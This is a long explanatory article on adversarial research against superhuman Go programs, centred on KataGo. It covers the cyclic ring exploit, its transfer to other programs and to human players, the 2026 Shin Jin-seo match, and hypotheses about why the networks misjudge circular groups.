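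So without search, KataGo's network can also misjudge the liberties of other large groups. Search corrects the mistake in time unless the group forms a ring. The strategy also needs space, and the adversary won with it only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

### How much search helps

The fully trained adversary used 600 visits per move in these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
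|---|---|---:|---:|
| No search | Protected | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Protected | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

The last two results are less precise because they come from 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 69 to 91% and 58 to 84%, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the decline from 97% is clear. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

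In the sample of games at 4,096 visits in *Adversarial policies in Go*, most of the adversary's wins were by more than 100 points, and its two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to capture one large group, and if the capture fails, it has almost nothing left.

KataGo does better at higher visits, but this may be because it builds fewer rings or because the adversary predicts its moves less well. To test whether search also makes KataGo better at judging rings, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits it preferred a winning move in eight of them, so search does improve its judgement of these positions.

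The adversary partly made up for this by setting longer traps. In 25 games against KataGo with fewer visits, the last chance to save the ring came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that a more fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before. KataGo then has to search further ahead to reach a position that its network evaluates correctly. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

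The win rates in the table may understate how vulnerable KataGo is. An earlier analysis of ten games that the adversary lost found a complete or nearly complete ring in each. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. The adversary lost nine of 50 games at one million visits, and five of those losses included a position from which it could have won with perfect play. The recursive search found the right move in all five, sometimes by simulating as few as ten of KataGo's visits.

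### Was KataGo really playing at a superhuman level?

Nobody had tested this KataGo network against top professionals at high visits, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through a chain of comparisons with other programs. They started with ELF OpenGo, an open program whose prototype won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 players, using 80,000 visits per move. They assumed that this prototype would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, who was then rated 3,845. This win rate corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. The final version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger than the prototype, and an older KataGo network was roughly equal to that final version.

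The older network, with 1,600 visits, lost only 27 of 3,200 games against the newer one without search, which corresponds to a lead of about 823 points. Raising its visits from 1,600 to 80,000 would add another 834 by extrapolation. The newer network without search therefore has an estimated rating of

$$3845+400+150-834-823\approx 2738$$

In matches between versions of KataGo, search added about 325 points at eight visits and 1,762 at 512, which puts KataGo's rating at roughly 4,500 with 512 visits.

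The assumption about the best human has the weakest support. Winning 20 games out of 20 supports a win rate of only about 83% at the usual confidence level. Using 83% instead of 90% would lower every rating by about 120 points, and KataGo would still be about 500 points above the best human at 512 visits. As a separate check, Wang and colleagues looked at KGS, an online Go server, where a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked alongside the top 100 European players. The exact threshold for superhuman play is uncertain, but KataGo with 4,096 visits is well beyond it.

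### A novice beats the adversary

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, played against the adversaries to test whether they had become strong players in general. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5, according to the game records on the page *Human games*.

Four games by one person are a small sample, but Wang and colleagues also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

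If the adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits through better general play, its Elo rating would be more than 600 points higher than KataGo's. That would put it above 5,000, and a novice would have practically no chance against it. Better general play therefore cannot explain its wins.

Wang and colleagues point out a flaw in the test. The adversary's search assumed that its human opponents would play like KataGo, so it may have set traps that people would never fall into. They doubt that an accurate model of its opponents would have helped much, because its attacks transferred poorly even between different KataGo networks. An adversary trained against the final network did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against the much weaker network at the start of the curriculum. When that early network was far ahead, it often made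 unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save its groups.

### Transfer to other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other open programs that learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs searched deeply enough to win most games against KataGo with 128 visits, which is itself superhuman.

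The adversary had never trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and in these matches its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than theirs. The results therefore do not show how well an adversary trained against either program would do.

Still, even the best human players almost never beat such programs. Wang and colleagues estimate that ELF OpenGo was rated at least 4,395 at these settings. A player who wins 3.5% of games against it should be rated about 576 points lower, at around 3,820, almost level with the best human. The adversary played like a novice, so its few wins are good evidence of a specific weakness. People later copied the strategy and beat both programs.

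The attack on KataGo transfers to two other programs, so KataGo's failure is not an accident of one training run. The transfer does not show whether self-play or convolutional networks are responsible, because all three programs used both.

### Two related attacks

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues had developed a similar method at DeepMind in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). They fix the opponent's strategy so that only one player is still learning, which makes the game an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Their adversary also trains in the style of AlphaZero and uses the opponent's policy in its search.

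The researchers first tested the method in small games where the best response can be computed exactly. Against a random player in Leduc poker, it found between 86 and 99.6% of the possible gain, depending on whether it used a neural network or a complete table. In a much larger version of poker, it found nearly all of the gain against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. So a trained adversary can miss a substantial part of a weakness, even in a very simple opponent.

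Their main target in Go was a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2022 version of the study gives win rates of 90% against the replica without search and 65% against it at 800 visits. The replica is not public, and no human had played it, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with three other programs. The comparison with GnuGo placed it roughly among the world's top 300 players, and the comparison with Pachi gave estimates from top-100 level to nearly superhuman. The comparison with the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016 suggested that the replica was slightly stronger than Lee.

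Timbers and colleagues' result is useful because they worked separately from Wang and colleagues, attacked a different program, and also found it exploitable. Their result left open whether an attack could succeed against a clearly superhuman program. The program Wang and colleagues attacked was much stronger at high visits, and by blocking the first weakness they pushed training towards one that search did not easily remove.

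In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan and colleagues changed positions directly instead of training an opponent, adding one or two stones where they should not affect the outcome. In one example, two added stones made KataGo with 50 search steps switch from a good move to a bad one on a different part of the board. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search and more than 58% of the time at 50 search steps.

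Reaching these altered positions would require an opponent to dictate KataGo's moves, which no opponent can do. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker with that control could win more simply, for example by making KataGo resign. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find attacks that work in real games. But the experiment does show that stones with no bearing on the result can cause the network to make errors.

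Wang and colleagues constructed a position that is very unlikely to arise in a normal game. Black has a row of disconnected groups and can always win by connecting whichever two White tries to cut apart, or any two if White plays elsewhere. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the games. The cyclic attack is stronger evidence of a coverage gap because the adversary starts from an empty board and controls only its own moves.

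### Queries and computing power

Another objection is that no ordinary opponent could have won this way. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against KataGo and queried KataGo's network many times before each move. A chess player may use a computer to prepare for a known opponent, but can't consult a copy of that opponent. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo.

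Much of this computation went into running the victim, because the later stages of the curriculum required KataGo to search with up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did. An earlier version, trained with 4.7% of KataGo's computation, already won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%.

The adversary also searched less than KataGo during the matches. It used 600 visits per move when KataGo used 4,096 or ten million, and more visits did not improve its results. The computation was necessary to discover the strategy, but using it takes very little, and people can carry out the attack without a computer. Because attacks can transfer between programs, someone could develop one on an open program and then use it against a closed one that they cannot query.

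How hard an exploit is to find still indicates how robust a program is. Timbers and colleagues point out that, in theory, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit as well as how often the exploit wins. By this measure, blocking the pass attack made KataGo considerably more robust, because the next successful attack took about a hundred times as much training.

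Future attacks may need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticises the methods of Wang and colleagues and of Timbers and colleagues for relying on computationally intensive tree search. Its alternative, MADRID, looks for situations in which a system plays badly, and does so without training an adversary. An attacker could start from these situations, but would still have to find a way to bring them about in a real game.

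The objection is more convincing when applied to ordinary use. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and studied with it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited either weakness before the trained adversaries did.

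## Human players against Go programs

Training the cyclic adversary took more than two thousand GPU-days, but a person can learn its strategy by studying its game records. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, did this and then beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help during play.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine is a strong amateur. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives his rank when he was active as 6 dan, which it compares to an international master in chess. A player of that level would normally have no realistic chance against KataGo in an even game.

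Pelrine played most of his games on the KGS server against JBXKata005, a bot running a customised version of KataGo. It was the strongest bot available there at the time, and the research team had no connection with it. In some games he gave it *handicap stones*, extra stones that the weaker player normally receives at the start to make up for a difference in strength.

| Program and setting | Handicap | Pelrine's result |
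|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 on KGS | None | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 on KGS | Program received 3, 5 or 9 stones | Won at every handicap |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | None | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | None | One published win |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | None | One published win |

Wang and colleagues point out that a human professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. The KataGo network that lost at 100,000 visits differed from the one the adversary had trained against. David Wu had trained the losing network for a tournament, and according to *Human games* it should be at least as strong as the other.

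The samples are small, so 14 wins in 15 games are consistent with a true win rate of about 68 to 99.8%, and six wins in nine with a rate of 30 to 93%. The researchers give no win rate for 100,000 visits. Even the low ends of these ranges would be remarkable, because the best human players almost never beat such programs by ordinary means.

Pelrine follows the adversary's plan, luring the program into building a ring around a small group and then surrounding the ring. He has to make the capture certain before the program defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board that the capture wins him the game. In his one loss to JBXKata005, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

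His published game against KataGo at 100,000 visits follows this plan. By move 36 he had placed the inner group. By move 95 he had arranged the stones around it so that KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the ring. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in that area could escape capture.

The attack does not need to be precise. In the nine-stone game, the bot's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the setup harder. At move 141 his encirclement was complete but full of defects, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the surrounding stones. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost the group. Similarly, in its game at 100,000 visits, Leela Zero could have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it, but it did not, and it resigned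 at move 199.

Against Leela Zero, Pelrine did better than the trained adversary, which won only 6% of its games. The results are not directly comparable because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 in the nine games against Pelrine. Pelrine could also respond to Leela Zero's own moves, whereas the adversary was still predicting KataGo's.

### A strategy that people can learn

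One way to beat a program is to find a game it has lost and replay the important moves. Such a win reveals one bad line of play, and every imperfect program has some. A memorised line also stops working as soon as the program varies its moves. If, hypothetically, a program gives the expected reply 90% of the time and the line needs 60 such replies, the whole line works in only $0.9^{60}$ of games, or about 0.2%.

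In an online discussion that Wu joined, one of the researchers said that the cyclic attack was, to their knowledge, the first to beat top programs consistently without repeating specific sequences, even when the programs used substantial search. Pelrine won as Black and as White, with rings in different parts of the board, against different programs and from different starting positions, so he had to apply the idea to positions that neither he nor the adversary had seen. Unlike a memorised win, his results are evidence that the programs fail across a large set of positions with a common feature.

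Because people can describe these rings, they can also test other programs on them. Wu set up test positions with rings for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program trained in the style of AlphaZero, and found that all three misjudged them badly, as KataGo did. Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero also show that an opponent can create such positions against it in a real game.

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether Pelrine had really beaten KataGo. One argued that he had only carried out a strategy found by a training run that used a sizeable fraction of KataGo's own computation. Another compared this to a chess player who prepares with a computer and finds a refutation of an opponent's favourite opening. The player can't memorise every variation that might follow, so he has to learn a general idea and apply it at the board, and much of chess skill consists of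 doing this.

The second participant also noted how unusual the weakness was. If a computer found a flaw in the play of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, one would expect that only another top grandmaster could exploit it. KataGo, by contrast, lost to a program that plays like a novice. The question of who deserves credit for Pelrine's wins matters little when judging KataGo's weakness.

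### Other people who repeated the attack

Wang and colleagues report that other people reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (derived from Leela Zero) and Tencent's FineArt. They do not give the number of games or the programs' settings. The researcher in the online discussion also mentioned a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving it nine handicap stones.

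In a thread on the Online Go Server forum, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, amateurs worked out the method from the adversary's published games. One participant summarized it as surrounding a circular group from inside and outside, and added that getting KataGo to build such a group was a separate problem. Another noticed that KataGo seemed to treat the stones trapped inside its group as dead even when they still had liberties. This player used the idea to capture a large group, but neglected the rest of the board and lost the game. A later post reports a win against a KataGo bot using 50 visits per move.

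Fifty visits is slightly below both estimates of where KataGo becomes superhuman, so that win is weaker evidence than Pelrine's. It does suggest that the idea is not hard to learn. A participant in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a discussion on another Go forum, recalled that a 5-kyu player, an intermediate amateur, had reported a successful attempt about two months before Pelrine's wins became news.

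We cannot estimate from these reports how often people succeed. The players chose to try the attack, and those who failed had less reason to post their games. The program versions are often unknown too. Wu had begun training KataGo against the attack by the time Pelrine's results became public, and the participant who mentioned the 5-kyu player could only guess that the bots on KGS were still running older networks. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine later learned to carry out by hand another attack that works against a defended network. But he is an expert who worked with the researchers, so his success is weak evidence of what an average player could do.

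### The best human player in ordinary play

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 18 points. He said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported for *Korea JoongAng Daily*, and that he thought three stones would make him the favourite.

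Other conditions also favoured Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026) reported that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds, according to *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* (Korea JoongAng Daily). If these variations are search visits, KataGo was searching far more than it needs for superhuman play.

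KataGo won the first game. Its second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. He resigned after 245 moves, when the computer estimated that he was 28.8 points behind.

In the second game Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled a quarter of the board within about 50 moves, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. *Yangcheng Evening News* identified it as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated opening that used to give Go programs trouble. Shin won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and according to *The Korea Times* his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

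Press accounts describe ordinary openings, fights and endgames, with no attempt to capture a ring. Shin began the games with an estimated lead of about 18.5 points, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. This is a rough measure, since a player who is ahead may give up points for safety, but it fits Shin's view that he would lose without a handicap. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones. After the match he said he still could not be confident of doing so consistently.

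Shin, the best player in the world, needed two stones to win a short match against KataGo, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. The programs were not the same, and the reports on Shin's match do not say which KataGo network he faced. But a difference of eleven stones is far too large for a few years of progress to explain. Shin was trying to play good Go, while Pelrine was targeting one particular weakness.

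In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. The account comes from 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an item that a user uploaded to the Chinese news portal ifeng. Ke said that people play messy moves, the program follows along, and it slowly loses, even with nine stones. He called this exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength. He also believed that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

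Ke's remark is informal, and the item mentions no games, program versions or settings. He described people learning the method from weak programs built to beat strong ones, so he may have been repeating published results. His description is also too simple, because scripted strategies that played random moves rarely worked against KataGo when it used search, and Pelrine had to plan carefully around one particular shape. Nobody tested the attack on the version of AlphaGo that Ke faced, so his belief about that match is a guess.

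### What years of public use did not reveal

Go players found weaknesses in strong programs before 2022. One involves the *ladder*, often the first tactic beginners learn. A player tries to save a stone that is about to be captured, and the opponent threatens it again. Each side has only one sensible move at every step, so the pattern runs diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. The attacker captures all the threatened stones if the pattern reaches the edge or more of the attacker's stones, but if it reaches one of the defender's stones, the defender escapes, which is usually disastrous for the attacker. The outcome can therefore depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

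Many programs misjudged ladders even with thousands of visits per move. A participant in the Online Go Server thread said some players had learned to force Leela Zero into ladders. Wu solved the problem in KataGo with separate code that works out which stones a ladder can capture and gives the result to the network as an input. Programs also occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties. The liberty markers in KataGo's input reduced these errors.

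Some variations of the Flying Dagger opening require unusual moves, and a player who misses them falls behind. This problem needed a different remedy, and KataGo's training now includes a large collection of these variations. Wang and colleagues note that some other programs still play parts of the opening badly.

Players have also tried *mirror Go*, a strategy of copying each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. It wins occasionally, but it is not a reliable exploit because the program has many chances during a long game to find a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

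Go players already study ladders and openings closely, so they could recognise a program's mistakes in them. Large vulnerable rings of stones are much less familiar. Wu estimated that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play and usually makes the news. Pelrine's strategy also begins with a group that a good player would normally consider lost, so people have little reason to try it.

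People's trust in strong programs may have hidden the problem further. Professionals and amateurs study with KataGo and treat its judgement as more reliable than their own. *Yangcheng Evening News* observed that when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent almost always assumes it can answer an attack. A player who assumes this is less likely to test whether the group can be captured.

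KataGo had been public since 2019, but in most of the games people played with it, they were trying to play well, as KataGo does in self-play. Even a very large number of these games could therefore miss the same situations that self-play missed. No exploit was known before 2022, which was good evidence that ordinary opponents would not stumble on one, but much weaker evidence that an opponent searching for a weakness would fail to find one.

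Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier repairs, the ladder code and the collection of opening variations, worked because people already knew what was wrong and could describe it. Nobody can write such a repair for an unknown weakness, and some known weaknesses may be too difficult to fix by hand.

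## Why the network misjudges circular groups

In 2023 Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation for the weakness that Pelrine exploited. He thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch but fails for groups that close into a loop, and that convolutional networks are prone to this mistake. Tseng and colleagues later trained a Go program with a different kind of network, and the cyclic attack beat it too.

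### Confident until the capture

KataGo usually remains more than 99% confident of winning until just before it loses its ring. Wang and colleagues measured this error with the kind of logarithmic penalty that KataGo's training uses. In games the adversary won, the average penalty was far above its self-play level for most of the game. It came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end, probably because the capture had already decided the result. In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over a ko. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

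Search can correct this error only by reaching positions after the capture, because the value head is wrong in every position before it. The attack therefore looks harmless at each step, and the search gives it few visits.

Suppose that at each of White's turns the search gives the attacking move 5% of its visits, and that at Black's turns it looks only at moves that ignore the danger. These numbers are invented. If White needs three moves to complete the trap, the share of visits that reach the end is

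$$0.05^3=0.000125$$

On average, only about half a visit out of 4,096 reaches the capture, so the search will often miss it altogether. With 500,000 visits, about 62 reach it. If White needs four moves instead of three, only about three of the 500,000 reach it, and the search needs ten million visits to bring the number back to 62. Each extra attacking move multiplies the number of visits needed by 20.

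The search also has to reach the capture more than a few times. The low values first affect the position just before the capture, where the search now rates White's last move as good and visits it more often. The correction then has to spread back, one position at a time, to the move KataGo is about to play.

Wang and colleagues' tests show how slowly this can happen. In the ten positions mentioned earlier, KataGo found a winning move in two with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. The researchers also examined six positions in which the capture was only three moves away. KataGo found the right move in none with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000 and five with 500,000. In the sixth, it chose wrongly even with a million visits and needed 2.5 million to find the right move. These positions came from games against an early version of the adversary, before it learned to set longer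 traps.

### Counting liberties from stone to stone

The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked consists mainly of 3×3 convolutions. Each of these layers combines the information at every point on the board with that of its immediate neighbours. Information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. The layers do not share weights, so the network has to learn each step separately. It also has some layers that pool information from the whole board, but a summary of the whole board does not by itself identify which stones belong together.

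Wu suggests that the network uses this relay to count liberties. For example, a stone that receives a count of three liberties from the stones to its east, and has one liberty of its own, passes a count of four to the west. Another count travels from west to east. In a group that branches like a tree, each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route, so the stone can add the counts from all sides to get the right total.

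In a ring, a count can go all the way round and return to where it started. Unless it carries some record of where it has been, the network adds the same liberties again. To see how, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $m_i(t)$ be the count at that stone after $t$ passes in one direction:

$$m_i(t+1)=\ell_i+m_{i-1}(t),\qquad m_i(0)=0$$

If a straight line of 12 stones has four liberties in total, each next to only one stone, the count at the last stone is 4 after 12 passes. Further passes don't change the count, because no stone comes before the first one to add to it.

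If the line is bent into a ring, such as the border of a 4×4 square, and again has four liberties, every stone has another stone behind it. The count at each stone is 4 after 12 passes, which is correct, but it rises to 8 after 24 passes and 12 after 36, because each trip round the ring counts the same liberties again. The attacked network has 40 blocks of layers, which is enough for three trips round this ring. The example only illustrates the idea, since nobody has found this exact calculation inside KataGo.

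Counting too many liberties would explain why KataGo waits too long to defend. Suppose it is Black's turn, Black's ring has four liberties, and the white group inside it has three, with none shared. Black can safely play elsewhere once, because after White fills a liberty, each group has three and Black moves first. If Black plays elsewhere a second time, White wins the race. But if the network counts eight liberties for the ring, Black seems to have time for five moves elsewhere. A 99% chance of winning would be a reasonable estimate if the ring really had eight liberties.

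According to Wu, small rings should not cause this problem. The stones around a single-point eye also form a ring, but the network needs only a few layers to recognise a shape that small. These shapes occur constantly, and the network has to learn them to tell whether a group has two eyes.

### How rare the rings are

Large rings are much less common. Wu estimates that they probably arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are already safe for some other reason. If so, the simple method of counting works in more than 99.9% of games. A correct method would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, and such rare errors would do little to push training toward it.

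This is an informed guess, since Wu did not report a count of rings in KataGo's training games. He based it partly on how rarely notable cases come up in professional play. When KataGo's training began starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings, the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu took this as further evidence that rings had previously been much rarer than that.

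At Wu's upper limit of 0.1% of training games, the attacked network would have trained on about 57,000 games with such rings. His argument could still hold, as long as the errors the rings caused were too small a share of the total for training to replace a method that worked nearly everywhere else.

His hypothesis therefore combines two of the explanations discussed earlier, too little data and an architecture that makes the wrong method easy to learn.

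### Breaking the ring

In the online discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, another participant doubted that it fully explained the errors, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles such problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters.

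He illustrated the point with three kinds of position. In the first, a group surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself, and KataGo misjudges it. In the other two, a group surrounds and traps enemy stones without linking back to itself, and KataGo judges these positions correctly. The pattern is the same whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the stones inside. KataGo's error therefore can't come simply from treating surrounded stones as dead.

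Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with even smaller changes. They built a position in which swapping the colours of a few stones breaks the ring without affecting the score, any group's liberties, which groups are alive or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, even though this altered the score by at most one point.

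These comparisons are strong evidence that the loop triggers the error, but weaker evidence that the error is in counting liberties. Some of KataGo's other mistakes do not fit the simple version of Wu's hypothesis. Once a ring is down to three liberties, the network's input marks how many it has, yet the network's estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. Either the network fails to use these markers properly for rings, or it also misjudges something else, possibly eyes, because some eyes that look false in a ring are real. When Wu prepared ring positions for training, he varied the number of such eyes as well as the number of liberties.

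KataGo also misjudges some rings that have one stone missing, even though a count that travels only along connected stones would stop at the gap. The network may treat stones as connected when the opponent can't realistically separate them, as human players do. Without search, KataGo can also misjudge the liberties of large groups that contain no ring, as the early version of the cyclic adversary showed. So the network's counting seems to be unreliable for large groups in general, and search may be least able to correct it when the group is a ring.

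Wu was more than 70% confident that his account is broadly right, mainly in its claim that convolutional networks and scarce data together explain the failure. He allowed that some details might be wrong or that other effects might also play a part.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. Each main layer of the attacked network produces 256 *channels*, and each channel is a 19×19 grid with one number, or *activation*, for every point on the board. If the network treats rings in a special way, some of these numbers should change sharply when a ring is broken.

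Researchers compared three pairs of positions that were almost identical, except that the ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. The ring was already lost in two pairs and safe in the third. In all three, breaking the ring changed two or three channels in layer 26 across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe, possibly because the network's answer was then correct anyway. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the same channels showed nothing unusual.

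A second comparison used nine versions of the network from different stages of training, the last two of which had trained on positions with rings. Wang and colleagues gave all nine the same ring position and measured how far each version's activations differed from those of the attacked network. The versions barely differed up to about layer 11. In later layers, the most recent version gradually diverged from the others, and the difference was pronounced from around layer 21. In layer 26, the training on rings had changed the same channels that reacted when a ring was broken.

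This pattern is compatible with Wu's hypothesis, because a network that passes information from neighbour to neighbour needs many layers to detect a large ring. But the pattern doesn't show whether the channels in layer 26 hold a liberty count, a judgement that the group is safe, or some result of an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may not be the root cause, since the versions trained on rings had begun to differ several layers earlier.

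To confirm Wu's hypothesis, researchers would need to find the liberty count inside the network and check whether it grows as information goes round a ring. They could then change that count and see whether KataGo's evaluation changes with it. Wang and colleagues did neither. In the online discussion with Wu, a participant who had studied the inner workings of Leela Zero mentioned a group that had looked into a related liberty-counting problem, but said the group had not got very far.

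### A Go program without convolutions

KataGo, Leela Zero and the other open programs that misjudge rings all use convolutional networks, so the architecture was a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the main part of KataGo's network with a *vision transformer*, a design developed for images. Their version adds a blank row and column to make the board 20×20, then divides it into 100 patches of 2×2 points. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every patch draw information directly from every other patch, so information can cross the whole board in one layer without passing through the points in between.

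The transformer had the same inputs and outputs as KataGo. It learned only from games between transformers, so it could not pick up the error by imitating a convolutional program. Tseng and colleagues started with a four-layer network and moved up to eight layers and then 16, training each larger network on games from the smaller ones before it began self-play. The whole process took 563 V100 GPU-days.

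The resulting program was weaker than KataGo at the same number of visits. Its Elo rating, estimated from matches against KataGo networks, was 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and 3,974 with 65,536 visits. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, where it ranked ninth at its best.

Tseng and colleagues then arranged three games against professionals, and the transformer won two. *Vision transformer*, a page on the research website, describes the games. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points, but lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after falling behind in the Flying Dagger opening. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a rematch, and the transformer won by four points. It had trained without KataGo's collection of Flying Dagger positions, so it seems to have had the same weakness that KataGo's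 developer had corrected by hand.

The transformer was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer was not superhuman at that setting, but the adversary plays like a novice and should still have had practically no chance.

Tseng and colleagues then trained this adversary for another 409 GPU-days against the transformer, which used at most 2,048 visits per move. The new adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. It tended to build small groups inside the ring and fill most of the board with stones. In one game, the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255, which would normally have made the ring safe. The adversary built another group in the empty space and captured the ring at move 335. Pelrine also used a cyclic attack to beat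 the transformer at 65,536 visits in one published game.

For this attack, the extra training alone took 73% as much computation as the transformer's own training, and the adversary's full training took more than four times as much. The experiment shows that transformers can have the same weakness, but not that attacking them takes little computation.

Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for comparison, using a similar self-play procedure. The adversary that had learned to beat the transformer was also very effective against this network, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the cyclic attack early in training, and neither became less vulnerable as it improved. Stronger versions tended to be more vulnerable to the original adversary, but their judgement of rings may not have got worse, because weak programs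 often make unnecessary defensive moves that happen to save a ring. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given level of skill.

### What the transformer rules out

The experiment shows that a Go program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, but Wu could still be right about how the weakness arises in KataGo. He had said before the experiment that he had no idea whether transformers would do better, because his hypothesis was only about why convolutional networks might fail.

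A transformer could make a similar mistake for a different reason. Attention gives each patch access to the whole board, but the network still has to learn which distant stones belong to the same group and whether the group closes into a ring. If rings are rare in training, there is as little pressure on a transformer to learn this properly as there is on a convolutional network. Still, the same adversaries beat both designs, so their weaknesses are probably at least partly related.

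*Vision transformer* says that the result rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. That is too strong if KataGo's failure has more than one cause. The convolutional design may make the wrong method of counting especially easy to learn, even if other designs can also go wrong. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the shared weakness lies either in AlphaZero-style training or in deep learning more generally, and they considered self-play a likely candidate. But the transformer also learned by self-play, and its training presumably included few attacks on large rings, so the experiment can't separate an effect of self-play itself from a shortage of such positions.

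The causes may also reinforce one another. A participant in the discussion with Wu described a hypothetical network that cannot recognise rings in general. An opponent learns to build rings in the top left corner, and the network learns to be careful there. The opponent then switches to the top right, and the network learns to be careful there but forgets about the top left. Training could go round the four corners for ever. The cycle would stop if the network could learn what a ring is, even though an observer might blame self-play for it. The transformer experiment makes it less likely that convolutions alone cause such a limit, but convolutional networks and transformers might share one.

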